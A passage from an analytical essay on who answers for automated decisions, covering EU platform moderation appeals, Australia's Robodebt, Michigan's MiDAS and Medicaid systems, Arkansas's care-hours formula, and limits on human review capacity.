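The rule about staff is also weaker than it may sound. TikTok had roughly 3,700 moderators for the EU at the time. If they had shared its complaints equally, each would have had about 34 every working day, on top of their other work. A person could handle that many, but probably without much thought about any of them. Reviewers at Facebook and Instagram may also have little information to consider. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's provisional view that these two services don't appear to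 let users explain their appeal or add evidence. If so, the student couldn't tell the reviewer that her video was a record of police conduct.

Outsiders have trouble checking how much content moderation is automated. Platforms must send a copy of each statement of reasons to a public database and publish summary reports twice a year. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. YouTube reported 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative against user content that broke its rules, but the database held about 170,000.

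### Going to an outside body

A user who loses the internal complaint, or doesn't want to make one, can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost. Few people do this. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the centre made more than 10,200 decisions. It reviewed the content in 2,907 of those cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the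 cases it reviewed. It sided with the poster in 52% of cases about removed posts, and with the person who complained in 63% of cases about posts the platform had left up.

In the other 7,378 cases, 72% of the total, the platform didn't send the content. The centre then usually finds for the user by default, without having seen the disputed content. People who had lost a whole account fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and the centre received the content it needed in fewer than 150 of them.

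These default decisions make the headline figures misleading. Maynard reports that outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of cases and concludes that users win almost six times out of seven. Appeals Centre Europe's figure would be 88% if default decisions counted as wins. But a default decision contains no reasoning that the user could use in court and no finding about what the platform got wrong.

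A platform doesn't have to obey a dispute body's ruling. It only has to engage in good faith, and how often platforms comply varies widely. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses the records of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Of the people complaining about TikTok, 69% eventually got what they wanted, compared with below 7% for Meta. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in platforms taking such rulings seriously, but the gap between TikTok and Meta is too wide for that to explain.

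The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a more favourable figure for Meta, saying it had carried out about half of Appeals Centre Europe's rulings against it by August 2025. That figure covered only the cases in which Meta had replied. The centre says it still doesn't get consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions.

Facebook removed an artistic nude by a photographer in the Czech Republic, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, the centre recommended restoring the picture for adults, and Meta did so in March. International Media Support, a non-profit, complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The centre agreed that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

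A platform could obey every ruling without changing its thresholds. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a decision fits the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account, and its rulings don't comment on policy in general. It could recommend that the hypothetical platform restore a permitted post, but it wouldn't say that the strict setting removes too many permitted posts.

Organisations can achieve a little more by complaining in bulk. The Slovak group digiQ brought disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online, nearly all of it in Slovak, and the centre found against the platform in 84% of those it could review. That rate suggests a problem with how platforms moderate Slovak, which no single dispute could establish. The centre passed the group's findings to the Commission for a report on systemic risks. It had issued more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from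 digiQ and two similar groups, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### Demotion without notice

None of this helps someone who doesn't know that the platform has acted. Users can see that a removed post is gone, but a demoted post looks the same to them. They see only that fewer people respond, which could just as easily mean that people found the post uninteresting.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology law researcher, discovered in October 2023 that other people had trouble finding his account on X. He had shared a post criticising a proposed European law against child sexual abuse material, and X's software had apparently misclassified the post as connected with the abuse itself. X hadn't told him that it had restricted his account, and it didn't give him a specific reason when he asked.

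He sued, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in his favour in two cases. In one, it found that X had broken its contract with him, a paying subscriber, and had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to give him a proper statement of reasons or a usable way to contact it. X had relied on a term that let it limit its service whenever it liked, which the court held was unfair to consumers. In the other, a data protection case, the court ordered X to give him information about the automated decision.

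This is about as much of an answer as anyone on the losing side of a moderation system has obtained. X had to explain itself to a court that could impose consequences. But Mekić needed the expertise to suspect what had happened and the persistence to go to court over it, and most people whose posts suddenly get fewer likes have neither. The rulings concerned what X owed him and didn't require X to change how readily its software restricts accounts that discuss child abuse, so the same filter could have restricted a journalist covering the same law.

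Public records would help little in finding other cases like his. Trujillo and colleagues report that X told regulators about 20.9 million actions it had taken under its own rules in the second half of 2025. None of them appeared in the public database, because X sends it only decisions about illegal content. Appeals Centre Europe began taking disputes about demotion in March 2026, but users still have to notice a demotion before they can dispute it.

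### The Colombian cartoon

An outside body can review the policy behind a case if its remit allows. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers raised their batons. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it. A human reviewer had wrongly added the picture to a bank of forbidden images, and the software was removing every post that matched.

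The Oversight Board found in 2022 that 215 people had appealed against removals of this cartoon and that Meta's reviewers had agreed with 98% of them. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board, so the software went on removing it from other people's accounts. In Davies's terms this is an accountability sink, even though almost everyone who complained got their post back.

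The Board overturned the removal. It also recommended that Meta re-review any banked image whose removal users often appeal, usually successfully, so that appeals could lead Meta to correct the bank entry causing the removals. It asked Meta to set time limits for these reviews and publish how often it puts images in the banks by mistake.

The Board's rulings on posts bind Meta, but its recommendations only require a response, and Meta can reject them. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board has also agreed, for the first time, to review how Meta disables accounts, the area where the European dispute bodies have found it hardest to obtain any content. However, nobody else on the list of 215 could have made the Board take their case.

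### What each procedure can change

Getting a post back and getting a setting reconsidered are different remedies, and the procedures mostly offer the first.

| Procedure | Can it reverse the result for one person? | Can it reopen the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID dispute | Yes, if the claimant gives way or doesn't reply | No |
| Complaint to the platform | Yes | Only if the platform chooses to learn from it |
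| European dispute body | It can recommend this | Not in its rulings, though regulators can use the pattern |
| Court | Yes | Sometimes, if the setting or the contract behind it is unlawful |
| Oversight Board | Yes, for the few cases it takes | It can recommend this, and Meta must respond |

Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use outside rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems, but they give no example of a platform that has done so. The idea is sensible and would also save platforms money, because they pay for the disputes.

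Researchers outside the platforms currently can't match a removal to the appeal that followed, because entries in the EU's database don't identify particular posts. The platforms' half-yearly reports now include precision, the share of the software's removals that were correct, and recall, the share of violations it caught. Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall, so by its own account 4% of its software's removals were wrong and it missed almost half of violations. Elsewhere, Meta put Facebook's precision at 91%, presumably using a different definition. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' videos and comments and 99.96% for advertisements, which suggests that platforms are not all measuring the same thing.

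If precision and recall were defined consistently, outsiders could use them to detect a change in the threshold. A higher threshold normally raises precision and lowers recall, while a better classifier can raise both. If platforms published both figures every month for each rule and language, along with the results of appeals, an outsider could see whether a run of successful appeals about, say, Slovak news videos was followed by a change in the threshold for those videos.

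That still wouldn't prove that the appeals caused the change. Meta changed its thresholds in 2023 because of a war and in 2025 as part of a public change of policy. A dated log of every change and the reason for it would help if the platform recorded its reasons honestly. A trial would be more convincing. The platform could pick half of its rules at random and send the team in charge of each a monthly summary of successful appeals, while the other teams carried on as before. Independent reviewers would then check a random sample of removals that nobody had appealed. Fewer mistakes under the first set of rules would show that appeals had also improved decisions for users who didn't appeal.

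## Public benefits: who answered once the harm was known

A benefits agency that stops a payment by mistake can restore it, just as a platform can restore a video it wrongly removed, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent. The conflict between claimants and the treasury is hard to avoid, because almost any check that stops wrong payments will also stop some correct ones.

The conflict is sharpest when an agency's records don't show whether someone qualifies. The agency can pay until it finds evidence against the claimant, or refuse until she proves her case. This default sets the trade-off between their interests, though it may appear in the code only as an instruction for handling missing information. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system, software resolved such doubts against the claimant. In Arkansas, a formula replaced nurses who could have noticed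 what the records left out. In Michigan's Medicaid system, the software seems not to have used information that the state already had.

### How Robodebt invented a debt

Australia calculates many benefits fortnightly, paying claimants less in fortnights when they earn more. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated process, later nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The process took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period such as a tax year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

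Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of a tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment for the second half. In a simplified version of her case, with invented figures, a woman earns $26,000 between July and December and nothing between January and June. The payment is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $400 in that fortnight.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
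|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The payment she received | None, as she hadn't claimed | $500 |
| The payment due on the assumed income | n/a | $200 |

Averaging moves half her wages into the months when she was studying. On paper she is $600 over the limit each fortnight, so she appears to have been overpaid by $300 each time. Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to $3,900, although she owes nothing.

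Averaging was unreliable even for the treasury, because it could also miss real overpayments. If someone on the same payment all year alternated between earning $800 one fortnight and nothing the next, she should get $300 and $500 in turn. Her average income is exactly $400, so the software would calculate that she was entitled to $500 every fortnight.

People had a chance to explain the difference. If they didn't send enough information, the government treated the averaged figure as a debt, which it could deduct from later benefits or take from a tax refund or bank account. The plan covered more than 850,000 possible overpayments identified between 2010 and 2013, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Someone who had worked in a café in 2011 might therefore need to find payslips several years old.

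Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found they had done so fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Robodebt made averaging the default for anyone who didn't answer satisfactorily.

This failure could have been predicted without machine learning. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission and summarised his findings on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income throughout the year. Matthias's argument from unpredictability therefore does not excuse the scheme's designers, because their central assumption, that income was stable, was false for most of the people the scheme affected.

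The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) gives the scale. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. (These are Australian dollars.)

### Eight years to a full explanation

Responsibility for the scheme was shared between the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments and proposed averaging, and the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at each fortnight's actual income. In February 2015, officials sent Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, a document stating that the proposal would need a change in the law. He signed it and told them to develop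 the idea.

By early March, the warning had disappeared. The proposal for Cabinet didn't mention averaging. It stated that no new legislation was needed and that the government would keep calculating overpayments as before. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that ministers expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

Some people challenged their debts, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for them. The government kept averaging other people's incomes, so the appeals became another accountability sink. In early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme. The Royal Commission thought it was apparent by then that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it.

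Alan Tudge, the minister for human services at the time, used information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power, since many of the people affected depended on his department for their income. His conduct also made other claimants less likely to complain publicly, which weakened one of the few ways the losing side could reach anyone in charge.

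Amato took a test case to the Federal Court in 2019, and the government admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. It cancelled the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

Only the Royal Commission, which the next government set up in August 2022, gave a full explanation. It could obtain internal documents and question ministers. It published its report in July 2023. The Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* says the government accepted all of the Commission's 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

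### Who paid for Robodebt

The refunds returned money that the government should never have taken. Compensation for the harm came later, through a class action that began in November 2019. The first settlement, in 2021, was for $112 million.

The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen when they settled. Two claimants sought to reopen the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the payments.

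SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That total appears to combine the two settlements with the $1.763 billion in cancelled debts. But most of those debts were never owed, and the government had collected less than half of the money. The two compensation funds come to $587 million, about a quarter of the reported total.

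Around 125,000 people registered for the second settlement. The court awarded $35 million of it to Omni Bridgeway, which helped finance the attempt to reopen the case. The remainder will give registrants an average of at most about $3,500 each. People who repaid a wrongful debt can take $1,750 without proving further loss. Most others whose debts came from averaging can get $1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone can instead ask for an individual assessment, which offers up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury and includes some bereaved relatives.

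The settlement pays nothing to people who answered the government's letter with their own income records, and whose debts therefore didn't come from averaging. It also pays nothing to people who failed to register. One claimant objected that the poorest were the least likely to realise they had to register, especially as the first settlement hadn't required it.

Services Australia, the benefits agency, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026) that claimants can expect fixed payments by March 2027 and individually assessed ones from mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans to exempt the money from tax and from benefit income tests. The class action's funder has gone to an appeals court over its share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court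 over payout* (2026).

The government pays all of this from public money. The second settlement included a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Beach said this is hard to prove, but that the government would clearly have been liable for its officials if the claimants had proved it. Because the parties settled, no trial tested what each official knew.

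### Two findings of corruption and no prosecution

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy, Kylie Kilgour.

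The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, published on 11 March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, and none by the other four, including Morrison.

Kilgour found that in 2015 Withnell, who worked at Human Services, deliberately led two officials at Social Services to believe the scheme wouldn't involve averaging, when he knew it would. She wasn't satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, since colleagues might have persuaded him by then that no new law was necessary. She also thought the circumstances might make him less culpable.

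In 2017, Wilson, who worked at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of a response to the Ombudsman. She then told the Ombudsman that her department had dropped its objection because Human Services had changed the proposal. Kilgour found that she knew this explanation was misleading.

Kilgour wrote that she would have referred both officials to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. Because the anti-corruption commission can require witnesses to answer questions, the law bars prosecutors from using what they say against them in a criminal trial. The two officials' admissions finally explained what they had done, but a jury could not have heard them and would have had reasonable doubts without them. On Bovens's definition, the public got much of the account but not the criminal consequences. Prosecutors might not have done better without the protection, however,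 because the officials could then have stayed silent.

Both have since retired, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that the scandal also led to 16 referrals to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees public servants' conduct.

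The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the earlier advice and didn't ask why it had changed. Kilgour didn't accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. She thought he could rely on his department, which had failed to tell him and other ministers that the law needed to change.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the rejection as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. He expressed sympathy for those affected, but said that officials had proposed the scheme and that he had left the post before it began. He blamed the failures on inaccurate advice, and said events would have gone very differently if Social Services hadn't withheld its view that the scheme needed legislation.

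Critics think this lets ministers off too easily. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that a careful minister can always say "I was not advised", and that insecure senior officials have reasons to tell ministers what they want to hear. The Royal Commission similarly described how officials under pressure to find savings knew what kind of proposal Morrison wanted after he had promised to be a "welfare cop".

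The disagreement is mostly about whether a minister may rely on his department's latest advice when it changes without explanation, or must ask why it changed. If he may rely on it, the officials who wrote it must answer for the mistake; otherwise, he must answer for not asking. Kilgour was deciding whether Morrison had breached a duty of honesty or good faith, so her finding doesn't establish that he did the job well. But the critics can't dismiss it as a technicality, because she also rejected the Royal Commission's view of what he should have noticed. Three months later, Beach still quoted the Royal Commission's criticism of Morrison at length and called the scheme an "abrogation of ministerial responsibility".

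### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency began developing new software with private contractors in 2011, and wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible. The resulting system, MiDAS, identified fraud using logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions and consequences. According to Justia's summary of a later court ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the system found fraud if a claimant didn't return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

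People fail to return forms for many reasons. Suppose the agency sends a questionnaire to 1,000 people, of whom 100 have committed fraud. If 70 of those 100 and 270 of the 900 honest people don't reply, the rule would produce 340 findings of fraud, of which 270 would be false. It would catch most of the fraudsters, but nearly four in five of the people it accused would be innocent.

State officials acknowledged that the problems had affected at least 20,000 residents, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge*, which relays an Associated Press report. People who sued said the system's flaws had put them at risk of bankruptcy.

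The first of the claimants' two main cases, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in the state courts in 2015. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek money from the state for violations of its constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

In the other case, *Cahoo*, five residents sued state employees and private companies in federal court in 2017. Only one of their 12 original claims, that the system had deprived people of due process, survived the early rounds. Two companies that had worked on MiDAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, argued that the plaintiffs' injuries weren't fairly traceable to them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, they also argued that MiDAS hadn't decided the plaintiffs' cases entirely by itself, because people had been involved.

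The judge let the case proceed against both companies and some of the officials. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the companies were liable. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (2023) was still ruling on appeals six years after the case began.

The case was difficult partly because the residents had to connect each defendant to their injury. FAST and CSG could dispute how much of each decision their software had made, and an individual official could deny having made the decision. In *Bauserman*, the claimants sued the agency that had accused them of fraud, so they had less need to show what each contributor had done.

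### A formula in place of nurses

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses decided how many hours each person needed until 2016, when the state's Department of Human Services replaced their discretion with an algorithm. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

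Several recipients sued, saying that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, enough to reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary restraining order in their favour (Justia).

On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm because it hadn't given the public proper notice of the change, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Under Arkansas law, an agency must usually publish a new rule and let people comment before applying it. The department could therefore bring back the same formula by following that procedure, even if it still gave people too few hours.

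The department did so within days, using an emergency rule that required no public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court. The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two in April 2019. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*, the majority thought the emergency rule satisfied Griffen's order.

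The ban also hurt new applicants, who would get no hours until the department found another way to allocate them. Officials said the ban left them with no way to enrol people or carry out regular assessments. In 2018 they had 870 unprocessed applications, and 1,360 existing recipients were waiting for an annual review. The department could perhaps have gone back to having its nurses decide.

A notice requirement can still help the losing side, because people are much more likely to change a formula before an agency has built its procedures around it. Recipients could have told the department what the assessment missed, and nurses could have compared its results with their own. The emergency rule removed most of that benefit.

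### When software design amounts to a new rule

Arkansas had openly replaced one decision method with another. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that US agencies can also change policy through small changes to the software their staff must use.

Talbert, a data scientist, cites a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to recommend whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of people released. Because the agency changed the tool rather than a regulation, it didn't announce the change or ask for comments.

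Disability examiners at the Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of their decision. In one update, the agency stopped examiners from basing a decision on a particular rule. It said this was to prevent accidental use of the rule, which may have been a sensible aim. But if a program blocks a legally valid argument, a judge who later reads the explanation can't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or never had the option to consider it.

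Talbert would require an agency to consider public notice and comment when all of these conditions hold:

- staff must use the system for decisions that affect legally protected interests, such as benefits or liberty
- its design rules out lines of reasoning that the law allows
- it shapes the official record that courts review

The Arkansas formula probably meets the first two, because the nurses lost their discretion to award more hours. MiDAS fits fairly well, since its logic trees could turn an unreturned form into a finding of fraud without anyone considering other explanations. Robodebt was worse than an unannounced rule, because lawyers had advised that the government needed new legislation, and inviting comments on the software wouldn't have made it lawful.

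Many threshold changes would escape the test, because Talbert excludes minor adjustments that neither remove a line of reasoning nor materially affect the pattern of results. Agencies therefore don't have to consult the public about every update, but ten adjustments, each too minor to count, could add up to a very different policy. An agency would notice this only by comparing current results with those from before the first adjustment.

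Public comment also can't catch a mistake that isn't in the published design. If officials publish a rule that disabled workers qualify and a programmer implements it incorrectly, people will have commented on a rule that the system doesn't follow.

### Deloitte's Medicaid systems

Something like that may have happened to Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan. She applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans who are disabled or have low incomes, in August 2025. The state denied her application in September because its computer system, Bridges, hadn't registered her disability. Medicaid should have counted only half her earnings, but the system counted all of them, which put her over the income limit.

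Noon's case opens KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, an investigation published in July 2026. Noon takes eight medicines a day and paid hundreds of dollars for them while she appealed. She says the state staff she phoned knew nothing about the programme she had applied to. A disability rights lawyer helped her get the refusal reversed in January, but couldn't get a meeting with officials about what had caused the refusal.

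Deloitte, a consulting firm, has run Bridges under contracts worth about $768 million since 2006. At least 25 states have hired it to build or run benefits systems. Pradhan and Liss (2024), in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, counted 53 million Medicaid recipients in those 25 states and put the total value of the states' contracts at $5 billion or more.

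The company says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities" in Michigan. It adds that the states own the systems and set their specifications. Michigan's health department says it isn't aware of any widespread problem with how Bridges handles disability.

The state has had to revise its account of another fault. In September 2024, a lobbyist for mental health services warned officials that Bridges was automatically moving disabled people into Plan First, a limited programme that covers birth control and sexual health. The state asked Deloitte for a change, which took effect in January 2025. It denied the problem to reporters until they showed it the lobbyist's email. It then acknowledged the change but insisted it was "not to correct system errors".

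Deloitte's claim that the states are in charge is partly right. A state decides who qualifies, and it can order changes. But the Michigan contracts make Deloitte responsible for developing, maintaining and operating the system. In 2010, the state's auditor found that Michigan couldn't run Bridges independently because the contractor hadn't passed on enough knowledge. The state says it can now do so. If so, it has less excuse for not knowing why Bridges refused Noon.

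In January 2024, three advocacy groups complained about Deloitte to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. They set out their argument that October in Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint*. They say Deloitte is slow to fix errors it knows or should know about, and doesn't check for the same errors in other states. They argue that patients can't avoid the harm by choosing another company's system, and that nobody benefits when eligible people lose coverage. They also say Deloitte routinely charges states for necessary corrections, which often delays the corrections.

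The Commission confirmed receiving the original complaint, and a Deloitte executive called the complaint's allegations "without merit", according to Fortune's *A Tennessee mom lost Medicaid after the state launched a Deloitte-run system* (2024). A Deloitte manager testified in a Florida trial that the company had fixed one problem there without charging the state, and that he didn't consider it a defect. He acknowledged a separate problem, in which the system failed to load data needed to determine coverage for women after childbirth. Deloitte fixed that too, but he didn't know how many cases it had affected, KFF Health News reported.

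The government may benefit from such errors, although advocates say nobody does. When the software refuses an eligible patient, the government saves money, at least until she appeals. Auditors also have good reason to look for payments to people who don't qualify, while someone wrongly refused has to report the mistake herself. Even a malfunction can therefore favour one side of the conflict, and a government short of money may feel little pressure to find it.

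In Tennessee, patients sued the state in 2020 over a Deloitte-built system, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. Deloitte wasn't a defendant. In Florida, lawyers often get coverage restored by contacting the state agency's top lawyer, a route most patients don't know about.

States now have to rewrite much of this software to apply the stricter Medicaid rules that Congress passed in 2025. Many of the new restrictions exempt disabled people, so a system that fails to recognise a disability could apply them to patients who should be exempt.

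### What officials faced consequences for

Michigan's appeals and repairs were faster than the lawsuits, but most of the fast remedies helped one person or corrected one fault.

| Case | Time to a remedy | Who paid | Consequences for those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over four years to end the scheme, and about 13 before individually assessed compensation | The Australian government | Two findings of serious corrupt conduct, with no referral to prosecutors, and 16 referrals to the Public Service Commission |
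| MiDAS | Seven years from the start of *Bauserman* to the settlement | The state of Michigan | The state's $20 million payment |
| Arkansas | About two years to a ban, which the department answered with an emergency rule | The 2018 ruling concerned notice, not compensation | A contempt finding, which a higher court overturned |
| Medicaid in Michigan | About four months for Noon's appeal, and about as long to correct the Plan First problem | Noon paid for her own medicines in the meantime | KFF Health News reports none |

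Only the Robodebt inquiries found that officials had deliberately deceived anyone. The Arkansas judge objected to a lack of public notice, and the claim in *Cahoo* concerned due process, which an agency can deny people without lying to them. Michigan's changing account of Plan First looks bad, but its press office may have made a mistake because it hadn't read an old email.

Even the corruption findings were about misleading other officials. Withnell misled colleagues at another department, and Wilson misled the Ombudsman. Kilgour had to judge specific events, and she didn't have to decide whether it was wrong to make benefit recipients disprove false debts produced by a crude formula. An official who had argued openly for averaging, and accepted that some people would pay money they didn't owe, might have had nothing to hide from the other department or the Ombudsman.

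The concealment still mattered to the people who lost. If the proposal had stated that the scheme required a new law, the government would have had to ask Parliament for one, and members could have asked what averaging would do to a student who had worked for half the year. They might have voted for it anyway, and the woman in the example would still have received a bill for $3,900, but she would have known which politicians had approved the rule.

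## Whether human review and liability rules put someone in place to answer

Even if Australia's Parliament had voted openly for Robodebt's income averaging, each claimant would still have needed someone to look at her payslips. Lawmakers often try to provide that person by requiring human review of automated decisions. They also write rules that require a particular company or agency to explain a decision or pay for the harm it caused.

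### Why people want a human reviewer

A reviewer can notice information missing from the records. Someone reading Marie Noon's Medicaid application might have seen that she was disabled, even though the software hadn't registered it. A reviewer also gives the losing side a person to argue with.

Appeals often change the result. Platforms reversed at least 30% of the moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people, refused 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). That comes to roughly 300,000 reversed refusals.

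However, those reviews all followed a complaint. A patient who appeals has usually pointed out the mistake, and her doctor may have sent new evidence. A reviewer who has to approve every decision in advance gets many cases, most of them probably fine, and no one has pointed out the mistakes in the rest.

Reviewers also mostly find errors. Suppose an agency stops paying anyone who scores above 70, and a claimant is correctly given a score of 74. A reviewer who must apply the cut-off has nothing to correct. The agency could let the reviewer pay her anyway, but the next claimant with a 74 may get a different reviewer and a different decision.

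### Three minutes for each denial

In a hypothetical benefits agency, software proposes 12,000 denials a month and the law requires a person to approve each one. Four reviewers working 160 hours each have a total of 640 hours, or 3.2 minutes per denial if they do nothing else. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they have time to check 1,920 denials, or 16% of the total.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, analyse this situation in software companies, where AI agents can write code faster than people can read it. They think a person can take responsibility for a decision only with both authority, meaning the formal right to make it, and capacity, meaning enough time, attention and access to understand it. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when D has happened and nobody had both:

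Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

At the agency, decisions arrive 6.25 times as fast as people can properly check them. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once this ratio passes some threshold, reviewers stop checking and approve whatever carries a reassuring signal. The change doesn't show in the records, because a careful approval and a careless one leave the same entry.

They argue that adding automated checks makes this worse. If the agency's software puts green ticks for "identity verified" and "income verified" beside each proposed denial, a reviewer with three minutes will read the ticks instead of the payslips.

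The argument is mostly a matter of definition. Romanchuk and Bondar give no data on reviewers, and they say their conclusion doesn't depend on measuring where the breaking point lies. They also assume a sudden collapse, when real reviewers might ration their time. If 90% of the denials are obvious and take a minute each, the reviewers use 180 hours on those and have 23 minutes for each of the other 1,200, which would be plenty. But a wrong denial can look obvious. A Robodebt calculation was arithmetically correct, and nothing in it showed that the person had earned all her money before July.

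There is also somebody at the agency with both authority and capacity, just not over individual denials. Whoever hired four reviewers had the power to hire more, and could have divided 640 hours by 12,000. Romanchuk and Bondar's three ways out all depend on someone at that level making a choice:

| Way out | What the invented agency would do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Issue at most 1,920 denials a month | Most of the speed it bought the software for |
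| Put someone in charge of the whole batch | Give one official responsibility for the error rate | A proper check of each person's case |
| Let the software decide, with the organisation liable | Drop the individual approvals and pay for mistakes | Any claim that a person made the decision, in a legal setting with few rules for this |

The second option looks best for the losing side. Reviewers could spend 400 hours checking a random sample of 1,200 denials, at 20 minutes each. If about one in ten denials is wrong, this sample would let them estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. The remaining 240 hours would cover 720 appeals. The official in charge would see how many people the cut-off hurts, and could have the power to move it, which no reviewer has.

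### The human who takes the blame

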